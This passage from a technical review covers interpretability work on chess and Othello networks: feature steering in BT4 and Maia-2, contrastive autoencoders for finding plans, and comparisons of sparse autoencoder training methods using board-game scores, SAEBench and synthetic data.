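Lin and colleagues conclude that BT4 overvalues its defence and therefore overlooks the win. They point to two later features that change when the pawn feature is zeroed. One concerns an exchange of queens, and its value falls by 37%. Subtracting it twice raises the probability of Qxh7+ by only 3.6 points, whereas zeroing the pawn feature raises it by about 62. The other marks a possible rook attack on the king. Copying it from g2 to g7 lowers the probability of fxg7+ from 35.8% to 32.6%, but zeroing the pawn feature lowers it to 1.2%. These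 two features account for only a small part of the effect, so why the engine doesn't favour Qxh7+ is still mostly unexplained.

### Steering with a control

One position can't show how reliably such edits work. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) steered features in many positions and compared those features with random ones. They used Maia-2, a network that takes the board and the players' ratings and predicts the move that people of that strength would make. They chose positions where Maia-2 predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones.

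The researchers first trained linear probes on Maia-2 for 172 concepts, such as threats to particular pieces. The average accuracy was about 96% and hardly changed with the rating of the player Maia-2 was imitating. So when Maia-2 imitates a weak player, it still represents the threat it fails to deal with. The probe results alone couldn't explain why its moves got worse.

Jiao and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder and amplified the features related to each concept. In the lowest rating band, the share of positions in which Maia-2 chose the best move rose from 14.4% to 42.7%. Amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The probes detected the concepts about as well as before steering, which suggests that steering changed how the network used the information more than whether the information was present.

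Retraining only the final layer, with the best moves as labels, raised the share to 82.8%. The lower-skill activations therefore contained much more useful information than feature steering used.

The choice of positions favours steering. In 93.6% of them, the weak player's predicted move fails to deal with at least one listed concept that the strong player's predicted move does deal with. Drawing attention to a threat is likely to help when the player has overlooked it. The experiment doesn't show whether the same edits would spoil good moves in ordinary positions.

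### Looking for plans

Unlike a threat, which exists in a single position, a plan extends over several moves. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) tried to find features of plans in an older, convolutional Leela network by comparing good and poor continuations from the same position. For each starting position $s_0$, Poupart took a later position $s^+$ from the best line of play and another, $s^-$, from a worse line. The autoencoder received the activations for $s_0$ together with those for either $s^+$ or $s^-$.

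Its features are divided into two groups. The common features, $c$, should describe what both lines share, and the differentiating features, $d$, should describe what sets them apart. An extra term in the training loss encourages this:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contrast}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\|c^+ - c^-\|_1 + \|d^+ \odot d^-\|_1\,\big]$$

The first part penalises common features for having different values in the two lines. The second multiplies each differentiating feature's two values, so it is zero only if no differentiating feature is on in both lines. For example, a feature with the values 2 and 0 adds nothing to the penalty, while one with the values 2 and 1 adds 2. Poupart also trained a linear classifier on the differentiating features to tell good lines from poor ones. The method therefore uses labels for move quality, although nobody has to name the concepts.

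As a check, Poupart tested how well a linear probe could tell the two kinds of line apart in new examples:

| Features given to the probe | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.537 |
| Differentiating | 0.575 | 0.557 | 0.566 |
| Both | 0.584 | 0.571 | 0.578 |

The differentiating features do slightly better, although the paper's text states the opposite. All the scores are low, and the differentiating features barely separate the lines despite being trained to do so. If half the examples came from good lines, guessing would give a precision of 0.5, and calling every line good would give an F1 of 0.67.

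Poupart presents two example features, one that seems to concern piece safety and one that seems to concern threats by rooks. Poupart picked them by hand and interpreted them from the positions where they were most active, without stating a rule, counting exceptions or intervening on the features. On a workshop poster, Poupart (2024) describes the interpretation and the analysis of relevance as "shallow".

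A feature that separated good lines from poor ones well might still have nothing to do with planning, because a poor line often loses a piece and a feature that tracks material would separate them too. Leela's input also shows the board from the side of the player to move, so the viewpoint changes after every move and a feature can look different in two positions that are almost the same. Poupart suggests pairing only positions with the same player to move. A fair test would also match the good and poor positions for material, then change a feature in the starting position and see whether the engine switches to the other line.

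Lin and colleagues looked for plans by working backwards from a move. They listed the features whose removal most changed the move's probability, then measured how those features affected one another. In one position, BT4 sacrifices a knight on g6 so that a rook can checkmate on h4 on the next move. The important features for the sacrifice include a group on h4 related to rook attacks, and later attention features carry information from h4 back to g6. This looks like a plan two moves deep. Lin and colleagues don't report testing this position with an edit like the one to the rook in the Qxh7+ case, such as moving the h4 features to another square.

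They also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the engine's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7% of all the distinct features on them, which is far more than two random lists would share. Lin and colleagues interpret the small overlap as a sign that the engine works on its candidate moves in parallel. The network's design probably explains some of the separation, because BT4 computes each move's score from its starting square and its destination. When both moves started from the same square, the lists shared about 24 features.

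## Board games as a benchmark for dictionary training methods

Researchers keep proposing new ways to train sparse autoencoders, and they usually support a new method with two metrics, L0 and loss recovered. With board-game models, they can also check which method gives features that match the board state. Karvonen and colleagues trained hundreds of chess and Othello dictionaries partly to make this comparison. Few people need a better dictionary for Othello, so the comparison matters mostly if its results also hold for language models.

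### What L0 and loss recovered leave out

A dictionary can score perfectly on both L0 and reconstruction and still explain nothing. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for dictionaries trained on language models, describes the extreme case of an autoencoder with unlimited features, which could have a separate feature for every activation it receives. Its L0 would be 1 and its reconstructions exact, but the dictionary would only be a list of inputs.

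A milder version of the problem occurs in practice. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose feature directions could move only slightly from their random starting values. The language model predicted text from these autoencoders' reconstructions about as well as from those of fully trained ReLU autoencoders, and sometimes better. A high loss-recovered score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has learned the right directions.

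Asking people to judge the features is slow and noisy. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, crowd workers' ratings of features from Gated autoencoders, one of the newer designs, gave no statistically significant result. Ambiguity makes it hard to check features against text with a program. Anthropic counted how many chemical elements had a matching feature, but a program that searches for "lead" also finds the verb.

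### How the methods differ

Most of the newer methods try to fix shrinkage, a side effect of the L1 penalty. Suppose an activation contains an amount $a$ of some feature's direction. With a squared reconstruction error, the autoencoder does best with the value $f$ that minimises

$$(a-f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which is} \qquad f = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

If $a$ is 1 and $\lambda$ is 0.4, the feature gets the value 0.8, so the reconstruction is 20% too small along that direction.

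Gated autoencoders calculate separately whether a feature is on and how large its value is:

$$\tilde f(x) = \mathbb{1}\big[W_{\text{gate}}(x-b_d)+b_{\text{gate}} > 0\big] \odot \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{mag}}(x-b_d)+b_{\text{mag}}\big)$$

The first factor is a gate, either 0 or 1, and the second sets the size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate's values before they are thresholded to 0 or 1, so it doesn't push the sizes down. The jump from 0 to 1 provides no useful gradient for training, so the loss has an extra term that trains those values to reconstruct the activation through a frozen copy of the decoder. A Gated autoencoder needs 50% more computation per forward pass than a standard one.

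The method that Karvonen and colleagues introduced, p-annealing, keeps the standard autoencoder and changes the penalty during training. At step $s$ the penalty is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}$$

With $p=1$ this is the L1 penalty. As $p$ approaches 0, every active feature adds about 1 to the penalty whatever its value, so the penalty approaches a count of active features. For example, when $p=1$, one feature with the value 4 adds as much as four features with the value 1. When $p=0.2$, the single feature adds 1.3 and the four together still add 4. A smaller $p$ also reduces shrinkage, because the penalty pushes large values down less.

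Karvonen and colleagues saw in early experiments that training tends to get stuck in poor solutions if it starts with a low $p$, possibly because weak features switch off before they become useful. At $p=0.2$, the slope of the penalty is about 8 for a feature with the value 0.01 but only 0.2 for one with the value 1. To avoid this problem, they kept $p$ at 1 for the first 10,000 steps, a little over a quarter of training, and then lowered it steadily to 0.2.

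Lowering $p$ changes the overall size of the penalty too. A value of 0.1 costs 0.1 at $p=1$ and 0.63 at $p=0.2$. With a constant $\lambda$, the penalty was much too weak early on, and the results were worse than with a constant $p$. After each step they therefore rescaled $\lambda$ so that recent batches would have the same total penalty as before:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s\, \frac{\sum f^{\,p_s}}{\sum f^{\,p_{s+1}}}$$

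The sums run over all feature values in those batches. The study also included a fourth method, a Gated autoencoder with p-annealing applied to its gate, and the later post added TopK.

| Method | What limits the active features | Number active per input |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | L1 penalty on the values | varies |
| Gated | L1 penalty on a separate gate | varies |
| p-annealing | Penalty that moves from L1 towards a count | varies |
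| TopK | Only the $k$ largest values survive | $k$ |
| BatchTopK | Only the largest values in a whole batch survive | varies, $k$ on average |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each feature | varies |

None of these changes removes the incentive to store groups of squares, and some strengthen it. In the earlier two-square example, the L1 penalty is 1.41 for one pair feature and 2 for two separate features, so the pair's penalty is 29% lower. At $p=0.2$ the pair's penalty falls to 1.07, which is 46% lower than for separate features. In a TopK autoencoder, the pair feature takes up only one of the $k$ active features instead of two. A method can therefore fix shrinkage and still move the dictionary further from single-square features.

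### What the board scores added

The clearest new result was that dictionaries with 8,192 features scored higher than those with 4,096 on coverage (how well single features match the facts) and board reconstruction (how much of the board the features recover together). Karvonen and colleagues expected the larger dictionaries to be better because they have more capacity, but L0 and loss recovered did not differ between the two sizes.

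The gain in coverage from doubling the dictionary size gives only limited support to the board scores. Coverage uses the best match among all the features, so twice as many features give it twice as many chances to find a good match, even if the extra features are no better than the rest. Comparing the two sizes on the network with random weights would show how much of the gain comes from these extra chances. The assumption that larger dictionaries are better is also questionable, since absorption and splitting tend to get worse as dictionaries grow.

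The training methods were harder to rank. Gated autoencoders and p-annealing both improved on the standard method, on the older measures and on coverage, but their order depends on the measure. In chess, Gated autoencoders scored higher on loss recovered than standard ones trained with p-annealing. On coverage, the paper describes p-annealing as comparable to Gated in one passage and as a clear improvement in another. In the post's chess plots, which include TopK, p-annealing typically gave the best coverage.

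These comparisons are scatterplots without an average or margin of error for each method, so it is uncertain which of the top two methods is better. There is stronger evidence that p-annealing gets roughly the benefits of gating without the additional computation. Loss recovered and coverage plausibly disagree because loss recovered increases with anything that helps the model predict the next character, including facts that aren't on the researchers' lists, while coverage depends only on the listed facts.

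The same sparsity settings work best on both the old and new measures. The curve of loss recovered against L0 has a bend, beyond which extra active features improve loss recovered only a little. Both board scores were highest around this bend, where Karvonen and colleagues also found the features easiest to interpret by hand.

They measured shrinkage separately, as the number $\gamma$ by which one should divide the reconstructions to bring them closest to the originals:

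$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\hat{x}/\gamma' - x\big\|_2^2$$

A $\gamma$ of 1 means no shrinkage. Typical values were about 0.98 in chess and 0.80 in Othello, and p-annealing reduced shrinkage about as much as gating did. The board scores compare each value with a fraction of the feature's own maximum, so they can't detect shrinkage that multiplies all of a feature's values by the same factor. Checking $\gamma$ is therefore still necessary before editing features or running the model on reconstructions.

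### Eight types of autoencoder on Othello-GPT

Cao and colleagues compared eight dictionary designs: the four from Karvonen and colleagues' paper, TopK, BatchTopK, SpaDE (which compares activations with stored points) and an angle-based version of SpaDE. Each dictionary had 8,192 features. Cao and colleagues took five of the dictionaries from Karvonen and colleagues' released collection and trained the other three on rescaled activations.

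With each dictionary type's default settings, L0 (the average number of active features) ranged from about 32 to 1,808, so comparing the types directly would mostly have compared levels of sparsity. Cao and colleagues found the best setting for each type, averaged the eight L0 values to get a target of 219, and chose the dictionary of each type closest to that target. The chosen dictionaries had L0 values from 184 to 260. Their F1 scores for board reconstruction still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so L0 alone is a poor predictor of how much of the board a dictionary preserves. A common target can also put some types at a disadvantage, because a type that works best with 50 active features is evaluated with about four times as many.

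The study's appendix also shows that the Othello coverage score can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667, because the released scoring code leaves out the 64 facts about empty squares but still divides by all 192 square states. If the published 0.52 came from the same code, the average F1 over the 128 disc facts was 0.78. The result for dictionaries trained on a random network is consistent with this reading, since their 0.27 becomes 0.41, about what always-on detectors would get. The correction multiplies every Othello score by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking of methods, but it makes single features look much closer to the probes.

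Cao and colleagues used these dictionaries in their detector for illegal moves, which is based on the distance between consecutive activations:

$$d_t = \|z_t - z_{t-1}\|_2$$

They compared each distance with the usual distance at that point in legal games and gave shorter distances a higher score. The detector then subtracted the average score over the previous four moves from the average over the current move and the next three. To test it, they replaced one move in each of 500 games with an illegal one and compared the result with that of a legal replacement in the same game.

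The AUROC on the residual stream was about 0.68 overall, but it was 0.76 for illegal moves that trap nothing and 0.60 for illegal moves onto occupied squares. When Cao and colleagues instead measured the distances between lists of feature values, several types of autoencoder improved the AUROC and others didn't. Gated autoencoders did best, at about 0.75.

The ranking measures how useful each dictionary is for this detector, so a good score need not mean that a dictionary's features match the board's squares. Suppose a dictionary had perfect features for "mine" and "yours" on every square. After an ordinary move, the player to move changes, so every disc that doesn't flip changes its label. A flipped disc keeps its label, because it was "yours" for the old player and is "yours" for the new one. With 20 discs on the board, a legal move that flips two would change 18 labels, and an illegal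 move that flips none would change all 20. If the network treated the illegal move this way, the illegal move's step would be longer than the legal one's, but the detector looks for shorter steps.

Zhang observed that TopK's fixed number of active features harmed interpretability on the smaller Othello board, which bears more directly on feature quality. Researchers could check this with the existing board scores by splitting them by move number and comparing TopK with BatchTopK, which lets the number of active features vary.

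JumpReLU, which Zhang chose, needed careful tuning. With the optimiser's usual momentum setting, the thresholds overshot and switched off too many features, and the accuracy of the model's moves fell from 99.5% to about 98.4%. Using the same optimiser settings for every method in a comparison could make JumpReLU look worse than it is.

### Do the rankings hold for language models?

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues tested seven training methods on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, using more than 200 dictionaries and eight measures. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) instead generated artificial activations from 16,384 known features so that they could check the learned features directly. The table compares these findings with those from the board games.

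| Comparison | Chess and Othello | Language models | Artificial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard method | behind Gated and p-annealing | behind on most measures | poor on all main measures |
| Gated against p-annealing | Gated better on loss recovered, p-annealing at least equal on coverage | Gated better on loss recovered, p-annealing better on absorption | not compared |
| Larger dictionaries | better | better reconstruction, often worse separation of concepts | one size |
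| Matryoshka | not compared | best on five of eight measures | best features |
| Supervised probes | better than dictionaries | usually better than dictionaries | better than dictionaries |

The results for Gated and p-annealing are the best evidence that rankings can transfer. In both settings, Gated autoencoders preserved the model's predictions better, and p-annealing did as well or better on a label-based test. The two label-based tests measure different things, though, because absorption is only one reason a feature can match a fact badly.

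The evidence on dictionary size doesn't transfer as well. As dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, scores for loss recovered and automatic interpretability generally improved, but absorption got worse for every method. Matryoshka autoencoders were the least affected. A Matryoshka autoencoder has to rebuild the activation from its first few features alone, then from a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. This helps keep general concepts in the early features instead of splitting them up.

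The rankings differed even between the two language models. In a test called spurious correlation removal, Matryoshka autoencoders had an advantage on Gemma-2-2B but not on Pythia-160M. In this test, researchers train a classifier that confuses two properties, such as profession and gender, then switch off the features for one of them to see whether the confusion goes away. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues suspect that the smaller model represents such concepts poorly. That explanation wouldn't apply to Othello-GPT, which is also small but represents the board almost perfectly.

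Another explanation is that the tests are unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, checked six of the SAEBench measures and found serious faults in two of them. On artificial data, spurious correlation removal gave a perfect dictionary a lower score than it gave 11 of 35 trained ones. Targeted probe perturbation tests whether switching off the features for one class leaves the other classes unaffected. When the test switched off 500 features, autoencoders scored lower as their training progressed. Both measures are among the five on which Matryoshka autoencoders led, so there is less evidence for their lead on language models than that count suggests.

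Chanin also trained four similar Matryoshka variants, each with three random seeds. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. The average correlation between the rankings from different scores was 0.44 for very different autoencoders, but only 0.08 for the similar variants. If language-model tests rank similar autoencoders this inconsistently, they can't show whether a small improvement found in chess carries over to language models.

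The artificial data ranks the training methods more clearly. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained autoencoders with 4,096 features and scored each learned feature as a detector for the true feature it resembled most. Matryoshka autoencoders had the highest average F1 among the autoencoders, about 0.88. JumpReLU and BatchTopK scored almost the same as each other, and standard autoencoders did poorly. Logistic-regression probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common true features.

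The best reconstructions came from Matching Pursuit, which picks features one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next. However, its features matched the true ones poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the true directions overlap more, its reconstructions improved while its features got worse. This is direct evidence that a method can improve reconstruction without finding better features, which was the suspicion that motivated the board scores.

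The F1 of 0.88 isn't comparable with coverage in the board games. This F1 compares each learned feature with the nearest true one, so a dictionary whose features all matched true ones perfectly could score 1 even if it found only a quarter of them. Coverage is measured across all the board-state facts being tested, so any the dictionary missed would lower its score.

The most consistent finding is that probes beat dictionaries in all three settings. For language models, much of the evidence comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks for Gemma-2-9B, such as recognising front-page headlines. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best of several ordinary classifiers, then repeated the choice with classifiers based on autoencoder features added to the options. They chose an autoencoder-based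 classifier on 14 of the tasks, but adding these classifiers to the options slightly lowered average performance on new data.

Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help most when good labels were scarce. They tried as few as two training examples, very uneven classes, and randomly changing up to half the labels, and found no average gain. On eight tasks where the test examples differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language, the feature-based classifiers often did worse. These tests measure whether features help someone who already knows what to look for. A dictionary that fails them could still help a researcher notice something unexpected, which is harder to score in any of the three settings.

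### The case for using games, and the case against

The strongest argument for games is that they combine exact labels with a network that nobody designed to suit the method. Artificial data offers more complete answers, because researchers know the true features as well as the facts they represent. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had to decide how those features combine, overlap and depend on one another, and they warn that real networks may contain "unknown unknowns" that their data leaves out. Othello-GPT's features and the relationships between them came from training. Scoring a game dictionary takes minutes, while the SAEBench design allows one to two hours.

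The board scores pass some of the checks that the weaker SAEBench measures fail. Supervised probes, the nearest thing to a perfect dictionary, score above every autoencoder, and dictionaries from random networks score far below the autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary between seeds or whether they rise steadily during training. Both would be easy to test, and without those results it's hard to say how small a difference between methods the board scores can detect.

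One objection to coverage is that researchers choose which board facts to test, so the rankings depend on whether single squares are the right units. Board reconstruction gives more credit to features that represent groups of squares, but it doesn't measure how neatly the dictionary divides the board. A method that scores well on both metrics is a safer choice than the leader on either one alone.

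Othello-GPT, with about 25 million parameters, is also far smaller than today's leading language models. According to the post, the best design for a game model may not be best for a language model.

Othello also has an unusually high share of active features. An average position has about 34 discs, so roughly 27% of the 128 disc facts are true at once. The artificial data also has about 34 active features at a time, but out of 16,384, or 0.2%. Sparse autoencoders assume that few features are active, which is less true of Othello. Chess is a better test in this respect, since at most 32 of its 768 piece facts can be true together. Its games also come from people, its facts range from common ones such as check to rare ones such as en passant, and the model has to combine several characters into one move, much as a language model combines pieces of words.

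Training Matryoshka autoencoders on Chess-GPT would test transfer more directly. They lead on artificial data and on several language-model measures, but neither Karvonen and colleagues' comparison nor Cao and colleagues' includes them. Chess has nested facts of the kind they are meant to handle, since a knight on f3 is also a piece on f3. If they beat BatchTopK on coverage across several seeds, with the same dictionary size and L0, the chess ranking would agree with the artificial-data and language-model rankings on a method that reconstruction alone would have placed lower.
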